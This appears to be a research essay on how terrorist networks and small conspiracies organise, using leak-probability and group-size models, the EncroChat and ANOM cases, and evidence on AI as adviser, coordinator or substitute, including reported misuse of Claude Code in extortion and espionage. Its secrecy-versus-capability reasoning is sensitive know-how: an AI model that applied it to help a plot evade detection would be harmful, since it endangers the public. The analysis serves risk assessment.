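The statement of reasons for the Australian Government's *Criminal Code (Terrorist Organisation–Terrorgram) Regulations 2025* explains how Terrorgram divided roles. Leaders ran channels and distributed material, but generally did not organise attacks. Followers were supposed to plan and pay for their own attacks. In return, the network offered them fame by celebrating killers as "saints". One publication had 24 authors, so members did divide some work among strangers, but it was writing and design rather than attacks.

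Not every attack was leaderless. According to ProPublica, members of the Collective spent three years coaching the man who attacked a bar in Bratislava, starting when he was 16. This is closer to the work of Islamic State's online planners than to Beam's phantom cells.

ProPublica and FRONTLINE linked 35 crimes to the network. They counted a crime if the person behind it had posted in the network's chats, followed its accounts or belonged to a group whose leaders took part. Some of these people might have acted without that connection. The US and Australian governments attribute the following attacks to the network's influence.

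| Attack | People killed |
|---|---|
| Bar in Bratislava, Slovakia, October 2022 | 2 |
| Two schools in Aracruz, Brazil, 2022 | 4 |
| Shop in Jacksonville, Florida, August 2023 | 3 |
| Outside a mosque in Eskişehir, Turkey, August 2024 | 0 (five wounded) |

The network's main role model was the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. The Australian statement names three later killers inspired by him, who killed 23 people in El Paso, 10 in Buffalo and 3 in Jacksonville. Three cases can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that imitators kill more people than he did, even in a subculture that admires high death tolls.

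#### Prosecutions and what remains

Slovakia convicted Beňadik in 2022. Dallas Humber, a Californian who helped lead the Collective from 2022, received 30 years in prison in December 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Transnational Terrorist Group Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison*. Althorpe received 20 years in March 2026. Global News' *Ontario man sentenced to 20 years after pleading guilty to terrorism charges* reports the judge's view that Althorpe had inspired at least six attacks and that nobody could ever erase his propaganda. Humber's co-defendant, Matthew Allison, denied inciting violence and planned a free-speech defence, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A “Goofy” DJ’s Secret Life*.

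Britain designated the Collective a terrorist organisation in April 2024, followed by the United States in January 2025, Australia that June and Canada that December (Government of Canada, 2025). Canada's listing freezes the group's property, which matters little to a network that runs on almost no money. Australia's listing is a more serious obstacle because it makes it a crime to join, recruit for or support the organisation.

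The arrests removed the best-known leaders, but the wider scene continued. According to Raw Story's *‘Ruthless neo-Nazi terrorist’ grooms new attackers from inside jail* (2025), prosecutors said Humber kept in touch from jail with members and other attackers. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Strobl schlägt Alarm* (2026) reports a study that found hundreds of young Germans connected through Terrorgram chats, and describes the scene as growing fast. GPAHE's *A New Wave of Neo-Nazi Accelerationism is Rising* (2026) describes arrests in Poland and Ukraine and new groups forming international alliances. GPAHE campaigns against extremism, so it has some reason to stress the danger. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) examines 41 official reports from European Union countries and finds that the security services still rank right-wing extremism below jihadist terrorism, but see it as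 increasingly decentralised.

People can imitate past attackers without having a political cause. ISD's *How the true crime community is fueling a global school violence crisis* links online fans of past killers to a surge of school attacks across 15 countries in one autumn.

Attacks have so far killed few people compared with a catastrophe. European Union countries reported 45 terrorist attacks of all kinds in 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *EU warns of chilling new terror menace* (2026). About half failed or were foiled, and the attacks killed six people in total.

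### How much harm imitation can do

Imitation works for simple attacks because a single person can see the whole method and repeat it. Imitators have much less to copy from a long technical project, because most of its steps happen out of sight and failed experiments in private workshops don't make the news. People who work separately may all repeat the same mistake, and nobody combines their results.

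Online groups can retain some of the lessons that Garfinkel thought leaderless movements forget. After a young man's attack on an Australian politician failed in June 2024, Terrorgram members discussed what had gone wrong and posted advice for others. This gave them a shared memory that the short-lived amateur groups Tucker described lacked. But they were discussing an attack by one person with simple means, and correcting that person's errors is very different from running a laboratory.

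Infrastructure is a possible exception, as Homer-Dixon's imagined attack on the power grid suggests. Suppose a network can work without any two of its parts but fails when three are out at once. If ten attackers each disable one part at a random moment during a year, and every repair takes a week, the chance that three parts are ever out together is about one in nine. If repairs take a day, the chance is below one in 300. Copied attacks often come in bursts after a well-publicised example, so imitators could get some of the benefit of good timing without a plan.

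The closest thing to a real example is the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British animal-testing firm. In the early 2000s, animal-rights activists put pressure on its shareholders, bankers and insurers. So many withdrew that the company survived only because the British government provided a bank account and insurance. Garfinkel, who describes the campaign, doubts that it was leaderless, because somebody obtained confidential documents and set the dates of protests. Prosecutors have also connected Terrorgram with plots against the electricity grid in Maryland, New Jersey and Tennessee, but none became a successful attack. A long blackout over a large region might kill thousands, but civilisation would collapse only if repairs failed almost everywhere.

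The other exception is a harmful design that others can use without repeating the hard work of creating it. In 2016 the creators of Mirai, a program that took over home cameras and routers, released its source code, and other criminals soon made their own versions. If 10,000 people try to use a design and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

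Software attacks are the easiest to copy because a program does the same thing for a beginner as for an expert. Someone copying a physical design still has to find materials and learn skills that instructions don't convey. But if the harm could spread by itself, one successful copy might be enough, and this is the most plausible way for imitation to contribute to millions of deaths. Somebody would have to create the design first, and leaderless groups are least suited to such long technical projects.

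## How secrecy limits the size of a group

A long technical project usually needs several people, and any of them might reveal it. If each member independently has a 3% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 11% in a group of four and 70% in a group of forty.

The **leak probability** is the chance that a member exposes the plan, whether by a careless mistake, by changing sides, after an arrest, or because he was working for the police all along. If every member has the same leak probability *q*, and leaks are independent, the chance that a group of *n* people keeps its secret is:

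(1 − q)ⁿ

Each recruit may bring a missing skill but also multiplies this chance by another factor of 1 − *q*. Growing therefore helps a group only while the extra skill outweighs the extra risk.

### Why managing people creates evidence

Leaders add to the risk of exposure when they try to manage their recruits. *The terrorist's dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) examines how terrorist groups control their members and whether the tools of control create weaknesses that governments can exploit. Members don't always want what their leaders want, and may pocket the group's money or attack a target that turns the public against the cause. An ordinary employer would ask for receipts and reports and dismiss people who misbehave. A terrorist leader also needs to control members, but receipts and reports are evidence of the group's activities.

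*The terrorist's dilemma* argues that leaders trade security for efficiency in handling money, because they can't stop waste and theft without keeping accounts. They also trade security for control over violence, because they can't restrain or direct attacks without sending messages.

Shapiro made the argument for a general audience in an essay summarised by Boing Boing (2013). From the IRA to al-Qaeda, successful leaders kept detailed records of who was being paid, what they were planning and how they spent the money. In many cases, capturing the leaders then caused the organisation to unravel. Leaders apparently ran this risk to avoid something worse, a chaos of overlapping and self-defeating attacks. The ransomware group Conti had the same weakness, since its leaked chats revealed its payroll.

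A leaderless movement avoids leaving most of this evidence by giving up control. The loss of control matters little if its followers only copy simple attacks. But a long project needs reliable handovers, as the O-ring example showed, and people make handovers reliable largely by writing things down and checking each other's work.

Most of Shapiro's evidence comes from organisations that ran long campaigns and paid their members. Five old friends with a single plan would have less need to keep financial records, while strangers who met online would have more, because they have no other reason to trust each other.

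### Secrecy against efficiency in a network

The game theorists Roy Lindelauf, Peter Borm and Herbert Hamers (2009) modelled a similar trade-off mathematically. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes their approach, which gives every possible network two scores and multiplies them.

The information score is high when a message needs few steps to get from one member to another. In the simplest version it is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members. The secrecy score is the share of the network that stays hidden, on average, when the authorities catch somebody:

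S = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

Here αᵢ is the chance that member *i* is the one they catch, and uᵢ is the share of the network that stays hidden if they do.

Suppose the members of a ten-person group either all talk to each other or talk only to one central member, an arrangement called a star. The authorities are equally likely to catch any member, and each person the caught member talks to may then be exposed.

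| Network of ten | Average steps between members | Combined score if each link reveals someone 20% of the time | Combined score if each link reveals someone 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone talks to everyone | 1 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Star | 1.8 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

In this simplified version, open conversation works better than the star when each link has less than a 50% chance of revealing someone, and worse when the chance is higher, whatever the size of the group. The review reports the same general pattern, but adds that when central members are at greater risk, the best networks are more complicated, with small cells or rings, because the middle of a star is then an obvious weak point.

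A group under pressure therefore gives up the open discussion that helps people solve hard problems. In a star network, unlike in the Polymath project, only the person at the center can compare two members' work, so nobody else can notice if he misjudges it. Aum Shinrikyo's secrecy caused similar problems.

The scores illustrate the trade-off more than they measure it. Multiplying them treats speed and secrecy as equally important, which a real group might not. The method also takes the number of members as given, so it can't show how large a group should be. It is hard to test because researchers can't survey a secret network. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that secrecy directly conflicts with observation, and that researchers have not studied the resulting biases well. A published map of a terrorist cell shows the links that investigators found and judged important, so it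 may omit the links that worked best.

### How quickly large secrets come out

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, the Oxford researcher David Robert Grimes (2016) tried to estimate how long secrets involving thousands of people last. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, would need an implausible number of silent accomplices.

He assumed that one leak from any insider is enough to expose the secret, and that outsiders never discover it by themselves. If *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it has come out after *t* years is:

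L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes estimated *p* from three real scandals, assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years before exposure | Lowest estimate of *p* per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee, where US health officials withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
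| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

Using the lowest leak rate, Grimes found that about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. The limit was 1,257 people for ten years and 125 for a century. The FBI leak rate is about 60 times higher, which lowers the limit to roughly 42 people for five years and 21 for ten.

The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. The formula works when the number of insiders stays the same, but Grimes also used it for cases in which they die or leave. In one of his examples the chance of exposure rises to 38% after 29 years and then falls, but the chance that a secret has *ever* leaked can't fall over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed out the error in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* three days after publication. Grimes (2016) fixed it that March in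 *Correction* by replacing *t*φ with the total of φ over the whole period. The limits above assume a constant number of people, so the mistake doesn't affect them.

The data are a more serious problem. Philosophers who write about conspiracy theories have objected that nobody knows how many conspiracies are still secret, so nobody can say what share fail. Grimes used only secrets that came out, and he accepts that this may make his estimates of *p* too high. But he also counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency as insiders, when far fewer people probably knew about PRISM. This makes *p* too low, and three cases are too few to show which error is larger.

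The leak probability for violent plotters must be much higher than Grimes's figures, although nobody has measured how much higher. Grimes's insiders were mostly salaried staff of government bodies, doing work their superiors approved of, with no detectives looking for them. A plotter has to worry about arrests, accomplices who lose their nerve, and informers like the three in Emanuel Lutchman's New Year's Eve plot. Applying Grimes's rates to a plot would wrongly suggest that secrecy hardly limits small groups, because even the FBI value gives ten people only a 0.5% chance of exposure over two years.

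### The best size for a secret group

An abstract model can combine the benefit of extra skills with the cost of extra leaks. Suppose a project needs five skills. Each member has each skill with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and leaks with probability *q* at some point during the project. The group succeeds if somebody has each skill and nobody leaks:

chance of success = (1 − 0.7ⁿ)⁵ × (1 − q)ⁿ

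With ten members, the chance that nobody has a given skill is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and the chance that the group has all five skills is 87%. If *q* is 5%, the group keeps its secret 60% of the time, so it succeeds 52% of the time. These inputs are invented, and only the pattern matters.

| Members | Has all five skills | Succeeds if *q* = 1% | Succeeds if *q* = 5% | Succeeds if *q* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
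| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 38% | 31% | 24% |
| 8 | 74% | 69% | 49% | **32%** |
| 10 | 87% | 78% | **52%** | 30% |
| 15 | 98% | **84%** | 45% | 20% |
| 20 | 99.6% | 81% | 36% | 12% |
| 30 | 99.99% | 74% | 21% | 4% |

The best group size, in bold, is 15 members at a 1% leak probability, 10 at 5% and 8 at 10%. Someone working alone almost always fails, however discreet he is, because he rarely has all five skills. A group of 30 has the skills but probably can't keep the secret unless leaks are very rare. The exact best size matters little, since at a 5% leak probability any group of 8 to 12 succeeds about half the time.

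The model leaves out a lot, including the difficulty of coordinating. If every pair of members has a 1% chance of being unable to work together, and one such failure would ruin the project, the best group size at a 5% leak probability falls from 10 to 8 and the chance of success falls from 52% to 37%.

The 52% estimate also leaves out materials and tacit knowledge. Suppose the group must also obtain a scarce material, or master a procedure that takes long practice, with a one-in-ten chance of success. The 52% then falls to 5%, and recruiting more people with the same five skills does not help. Practice also takes time, which gives every member longer to make a mistake.

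Leaks may not be independent either. An arrested member may name the others, and members who use the same phone service are exposed to the same weaknesses. The model also assumes that every leak stops the plot, but a warning does so only if somebody acts on it in time, and the police were slow to investigate Aum. If the authorities act on only one leak in five, a 5% leak probability has roughly the effect of a 1% one, and the best size rises from 10 to 15. Poor policing can therefore let a dangerous group grow larger even if its members are no more careful.

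Some contributors also don't know what they are contributing to. The London arsonists, for example, couldn't have revealed beforehand that they were working for Russia. But they could still reveal what they had done, and people who don't know the purpose of their work are less likely to notice when it doesn't fit with everyone else's.

### EncroChat and ANOM

Encryption and anonymity should lower the leak probability, because outsiders can't easily read members' messages and members can't easily identify each other. But digital tools also store conversations that people would once have had in person, and the police have a strong reason to target a service that many criminals trust.

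EncroChat sold encrypted phones for around €1,000 and promised perfect anonymity. French police began investigating the company in 2017, after repeatedly finding its phones during operations against organised crime, and learned that it ran on servers in France. They eventually gained access to users' messages, and in 2020 a joint French and Dutch team brought the service down. Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023), a summary from the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, estimates that the service had over 60,000 users. Investigators obtained more than 115 million conversations. By June 2023 they had made 6,558 arrests, about one for every nine users, though some of those arrested may not have used the service.

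The FBI went further with ANOM, an encrypted phone service that it secretly ran from the start. Criminals promoted the phones to each other as "built by criminals for criminals". The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates*, explains that a copy of every message went, like a blind carbon copy, to a server from which the FBI received the data. Agents collected more than 27 million messages from over 300 criminal groups. Demand for ANOM rose after the authorities closed EncroChat and Sky Global, so some criminals probably switched from a compromised service to ANOM.

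The operation had led to 800 arrests when the FBI ended it in June 2021. By February 2025 the total was about 1,200, from just over 12,000 phones, according to the same office's *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty*. The office also credits the operation with preventing more than 150 threats to life.

These cases show how one tool can lower the ordinary leak probability while adding a risk that all its users share. In the model, suppose a messaging service cuts each member's leak probability from 5% to 1%. The group size most likely to succeed rises from 10 to 15 members, and its chance of success rises from 52% to 84%. But if there is more than a 38% chance that the police are secretly reading everything, the group is less likely to succeed than it would have been without the service. Unlike the risk of ordinary leaks, this risk is the same for three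 members as for thirty, so a group can't reduce it by having fewer members.

The police may still be unable to read some encrypted services. The public learns about the services that the authorities have broken into but not about those they haven't, so these cases are not evidence of how often secrecy holds. Many of the users were drug traffickers, who do business every week and produce far more messages than a group with one plan. The investigation of EncroChat took about three years, and EncroChat's customers kept committing crimes during that time. A one-off attack could be over before a similar investigation produced results.

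### Sabotage from inside

An infiltrator who wants a group's project to fail can damage it from within instead of reporting the group to the police. This kind of sabotage hit the crowdsourced team from the University of California, San Diego, in the Shredder Challenge, a contest with a $50,000 prize for solving five puzzles made of shredded paper. The team let anybody join online and move scraps around a shared virtual board.

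At first this worked well. The team started two weeks late but solved the first three puzzles in four days and reached second place. Volunteers on the largest of those puzzles corrected 86% of mistakes within ten minutes. According to *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge*, the team recruited over 3,600 users but had no time to build defences, such as verifying identities or preventing changes to finished sections.

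Then members of a rival team joined. Iyad Rahwan, who helped create the platform, writes in Nautilus that thousands of hours of work disappeared in seconds as the scraps scattered across his screen. On the fourth puzzle, 342 people had made 39,299 moves over 38 hours, and one attacker undid nearly all of their progress with 416 moves in under an hour. The attackers later claimed to have recruited a crowd through an online forum, but based on the platform's records, there appear to have been only two people, using eight accounts.

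The team could restore the board from backups, but the volunteers had lost enthusiasm. Nearly all of them came back at least once, but they recovered from setbacks about ten times more slowly, and nobody new joined. In the remaining two weeks they completed about a tenth of the fourth puzzle, and the team finished sixth.

This is only one contest, and jigsaws are unusually easy to wreck, but any open group is more likely to include a saboteur as it grows. If one volunteer in a thousand is a saboteur, a crowd of 3,600 has a 97% chance of containing at least one, while a group of ten has a 1% chance. The obvious defences are to check members' identities and limit what each member can access. An honest project can do both, but a secret one would have to keep a list of who its members are, the kind of record that makes Shapiro's leaders vulnerable, or restrict members' access so much that they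 could no longer correct each other's mistakes.

### When better tools favour larger groups

A tool favours larger groups if it makes members harder to expose, and smaller groups if it makes them more capable. The table shows the effect of changing one input of the model at a time.

| Change to the model | Best size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None (30% chance of each skill, 5% leak probability) | 10 | 52% |
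| Leak probability falls to 1% | 15 | 84% |
| Leak probability rises to 10% | 8 | 32% |
| Each member's chance of having each skill rises to 60% | 5 | 73% |

Tools that make leaks less likely or cooperation easier favour larger groups, while surveillance, stored records and infiltration favour smaller ones. Tools that make each member more skilled, including AI advice that replaces a human accomplice, also favour smaller groups, because a plan then needs fewer people and there are fewer who might talk. A group can therefore become more dangerous while getting smaller, in which case counting its members would be a poor way to judge the threat.

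For projects that could kill millions, the time needed may be a greater obstacle than the number of skills. If a project needs ten skills instead of five, the best group size in the model rises only from 10 to 12, and the chance of success falls from 52% to 47%. But if each member has a 0.5% chance of leaking every month, each member's total chance of leaking is about 5% over ten months, as in the first row of the table, and 11% over two years. At 11%, even a group of the best size succeeds only 28% of the time. A tool that shortened the work would therefore help such a group more than one that only found more recruits.

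## What AI changes: adviser, coordinator and substitute for members

An AI system can shorten a long project by giving advice, organising people or doing part of the work. Suppose six neighbours are planning a summer fair. AI is an **adviser** if they ask a chatbot how to get permission to close the road, instead of finding somebody who has done it before. It is a **coordinator** if they use a program to match 40 volunteers to stalls and shifts. It is a **substitute** for a member if they use it to keep the accounts and design the posters, which a seventh neighbour would otherwise have done.

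AI advisers and substitutes let a group manage with fewer people, while an AI coordinator makes it easier to work with more. The size model from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much substitution could matter. The table uses the same inputs as before, with a 5% leak probability, and shows what happens if AI reliably supplies some of the five skills.

| Skills that AI supplies | Success of one person alone | Best group size | Success of the best group |
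|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 10 | 52% |
| Two | 2.6% | 9 | 56% |
| Three | 9% | 8 | 59% |
| Four | 29% | 6 | 65% |

When AI supplies four skills, a person working alone becomes more than 100 times as likely to succeed, but the best group's chance rises by only a quarter. AI could therefore narrow the gap between groups and individuals even if it helps already capable groups only a little.

The result depends heavily on how reliable the AI is and which skills it leaves for people to supply. If AI performs each of the four skills properly only 80% of the time, the lone person's chance falls from 29% to 12%. If AI is reliable but the remaining skill is a practical one that only one person in 50 has, the chance falls to 2%.

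### Advice in a real laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. It was unclear whether beginners could use such advice in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

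The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that used a harmless stand-in to model parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) did so, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

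Other measures looked better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group.

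Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values and their probabilities. They estimated that AI help multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62 (more than double). The estimated probability that AI improved success was about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

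The trial was also too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the success rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models turned beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit that would still matter.

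The trial provides little evidence about teams, because participants worked separately and could not message anyone. They also received a laboratory and supplies, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. A small actor would have to get its own laboratory and supplies and combine the tasks itself, and the trial did not measure how much AI would help with that.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

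The beginners' lack of tacit knowledge may explain the result, but the evidence is mixed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show good technique. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the AI group's chat records and laboratory notebooks. It focuses on a task in which participants had to choose the right parts on a computer and then assemble them by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right parts, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work.

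Many of the 56 had requested wrong parts along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used parts and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the manual stage may have been 41% (12 out of 29) rather than 21% (12 out of 56).

If all 60 people who requested parts had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished, twice as many as actually did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. Still, part of the barrier was wrong information, and a better model can correct that without improving anyone's manual skill.

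Rodriguez and colleagues compared models' answers and found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the size of any improvement in practice is unknown.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, inexperience protects society less than many biosecurity professionals assume. But inexperience was still a serious obstacle for beginners in the trial, most of whom failed at the harder tasks even with a laboratory, supplies and eight weeks to practise.

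AI already helps beginners much more with work they can do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised beginners' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. The paper says they were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. On one test that required long written answers, however, people with AI scored slightly lower than people without it.

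*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. If so, an AI adviser can more easily replace a group member who reads the literature than one who does the experiments.

### Who gains most from an adviser

A group that already has a laboratory and trained staff can use good advice immediately. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, reports that experts see a more immediate danger from organisations with these resources. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, one of these experts, says that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise but does not remove the need for it.

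The same article describes five cases, which Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use its chatbot Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some of this work might have been legitimate, since scientists do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics and develop vaccines. Some requests appeared to come from state laboratories, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of the *New York Times* analysis. Drew Endy, the Stanford bioengineer who compared laboratory work to a trade, told the newspaper that chatbots' net effect on current biosecurity risk was "relatively limited". He thought this could change as models designed for biology improve.

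There is less evidence about small groups. Digi24 reports that police in India investigated a doctor and several others who allegedly consulted chatbots for a plot involving a poison. It is unclear whether the chatbots contributed anything useful. Kempkey and colleagues note that several attackers and plotters used AI in 2025, but they found little evidence that it made them more successful than older methods would have.

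They nevertheless think AI advice differs importantly from a bomb-making manual, because AI can answer questions and adapt to a person's circumstances. A human mentor can do the same but might be an informer, whereas someone using AI can get this help while working alone and in secret.

But the secrecy is incomplete, because companies that run AI models on their own computers can monitor how people use the models. Anthropic found its five cases this way. Zhang points out that developers lose this ability when they release a model for anyone to download.

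Better advice does not necessarily increase the danger by the same factor as laboratory success. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

This is plausible, because a person who becomes better at laboratory work still needs a reason to cause harm, suitable materials and a way to complete the rest of the project. But it is only a judgement, and forecasters were wrong about the original trial, in which they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the central tasks.

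### AI as a coordinator

An AI coordinator could help a group find suitable members, divide the work and notice when one person's results don't fit with another's. In the O-ring example, replacing poor handovers with good ones made ten specialists more than 30 times as likely to complete a project. If AI could improve handovers that much, the change would matter more than a modest increase in any one person's skill.

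The forum post *Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?* suggests that AI might transform cooperation before it becomes good at inventing things. Its example is a software company that automatically records how programmers fix bugs, then passes each solution to the next programmer who meets the same bug. The post also considers that unreliable AI might instead mostly produce spam and make cooperation harder. The post is informal and offers no data.

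The author expects privacy to be an obstacle, because such a system works better when it knows more about its users. The obstacle would be much more serious for people planning a crime, because a program that assigns their work and checks their progress has to store most of the plan. This creates the kind of record that exposed the terrorist leaders Shapiro describes. A coordinator can therefore improve handovers while increasing the damage from a single leak.

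AI would also have to be extremely accurate to solve the recruitment problem. In the earlier matching example, a recruiter picked out about a thousand unwilling people for every willing one. If AI made him 100 times more accurate, he would still pick out about ten unwilling people for every willing one.

#### What Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang expect

Kempkey and colleagues examined coordination between armed groups, which already have leaders and members. They expect little change in the near term but possibly more later.

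The reasons given for doubting a near-term change are mostly political and organisational. Armed groups compete, disagree about ideology and distrust each other, and faster communication doesn't remove those problems. Successful cooperation also depends on long relationships that AI can't yet replace. For attacks to become more severe, groups would have to combine different abilities in a single operation, which requires much closer cooperation than occasionally exchanging money or weapons.

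Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to have a larger effect later, for several reasons. AI might identify partners with complementary abilities, and secure communication could make it less risky to contact them. AI could also take over routine planning and logistics. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups through training, equipment and money, and Kempkey and colleagues think AI could shorten that process for other states. But this example concerns a state and organised groups, so it gives little reason to think that AI could create trust among anonymous strangers.

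They rated two other pathways in the same way: AI-assisted planning, in which AI acts as an adviser and eventually carries out some steps, and the transfer of skills from war zones. Each cell shows the near-term rating followed by the later one.

| Pathway | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from war zones | Unlikely, then unlikely | Likely, then highly likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Moderate |
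| AI-assisted planning | Realistic possibility, then likely | Realistic possibility, then likely | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI-enabled coordination | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Unlikely, then realistic possibility | Low |

The ratings use a British government scale on which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "likely" 55–75%, so the later ratings for coordination are still slightly below even odds. All the ratings assume that armed groups gain access to sufficiently capable AI, and the paper doesn't forecast when they might.

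The pathway rated highest for success depends mainly on people learning from each other in person. Roughly nine in ten terrorist attacks occur in countries at war, where fighters can practise, see what fails and adapt. Kempkey and colleagues cite reports that members of Latin American cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn how to use drones. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators to the Syrian rebel group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham.

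Neither case shows a large effect. Cartel drone attacks were already increasing before the reported training, and the Syrian group had been making its own drones since 2019. The fighters also passed on human skill, not knowledge of AI. The cases fit Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that practical ability develops through shared experience, and they suggest that AI could be most dangerous when experienced groups adopt it.

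### AI as a substitute in cyberattacks

AI has replaced group members most in cybercrime, because nearly all the work happens on computers. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

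Besides writing programs, Claude helped decide which data to steal, used the victims' financial information to suggest how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. One person could direct a single tool to do work that the ransomware group Conti had employed separate programmers and negotiators to do.

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

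If human working time were the only limit, handing over 80–90% of the work would let each person do five to ten times as much. The real gain was probably smaller because people had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included login details that didn't work or public information presented as a secret discovery. The share of work Claude did is also a poor measure of how important its contribution was, since people still made some of the most important decisions.

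Several outside security researchers doubted how much the campaign showed. They said that Anthropic had published no technical evidence for others to check, and that the attackers had relied largely on familiar tools. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its models are capable and that it can detect misuse. It could see much more of the attackers' use of Claude from its records than outsiders could, but the 80–90% figure is its own estimate.

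The extortion campaign is the better evidence about small actors, because one person appears to have done what previously took a team. If Anthropic is right, GTG-1002 already had a state's support, so its campaign shows how AI can increase the output of a capable organisation. Both campaigns were attempts to steal information or money. To kill thousands, a cyberattack would have to disable something that many lives depend on and keep it disabled long enough for people to die.

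### Which kind of organisation AI agents can replace

An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps using software tools, can take over a task that a member would have done. Zhang's scheme is useful for asking how large an organisation a person with such agents resembles. It sorts attackers into five tiers of organisational capacity, each adding one feature to the tier below. It draws partly on Kilberg's classification of 254 cases of terrorist organisation. The last column of the table is an inference from the cyber campaigns, not part of Zhang's scheme.

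| Tier | People | What the tier adds | What agents can supply in computer work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siloed | 1–4 | Nothing yet, since the same people do everything | Help with most individual tasks |
| Group | About 4–12 | Informal leadership | Little need for it, since the user gives the instructions |
| Specialised | 12–30 | Defined roles | Many of the roles |
| Structured | 30–100 | Central command, with long campaigns and recovery from failure | Part of this, with people making important decisions |
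| Institutional | 100 or more | Lasting records and several projects at once | Parallel work and record-keeping, but not a practised staff |

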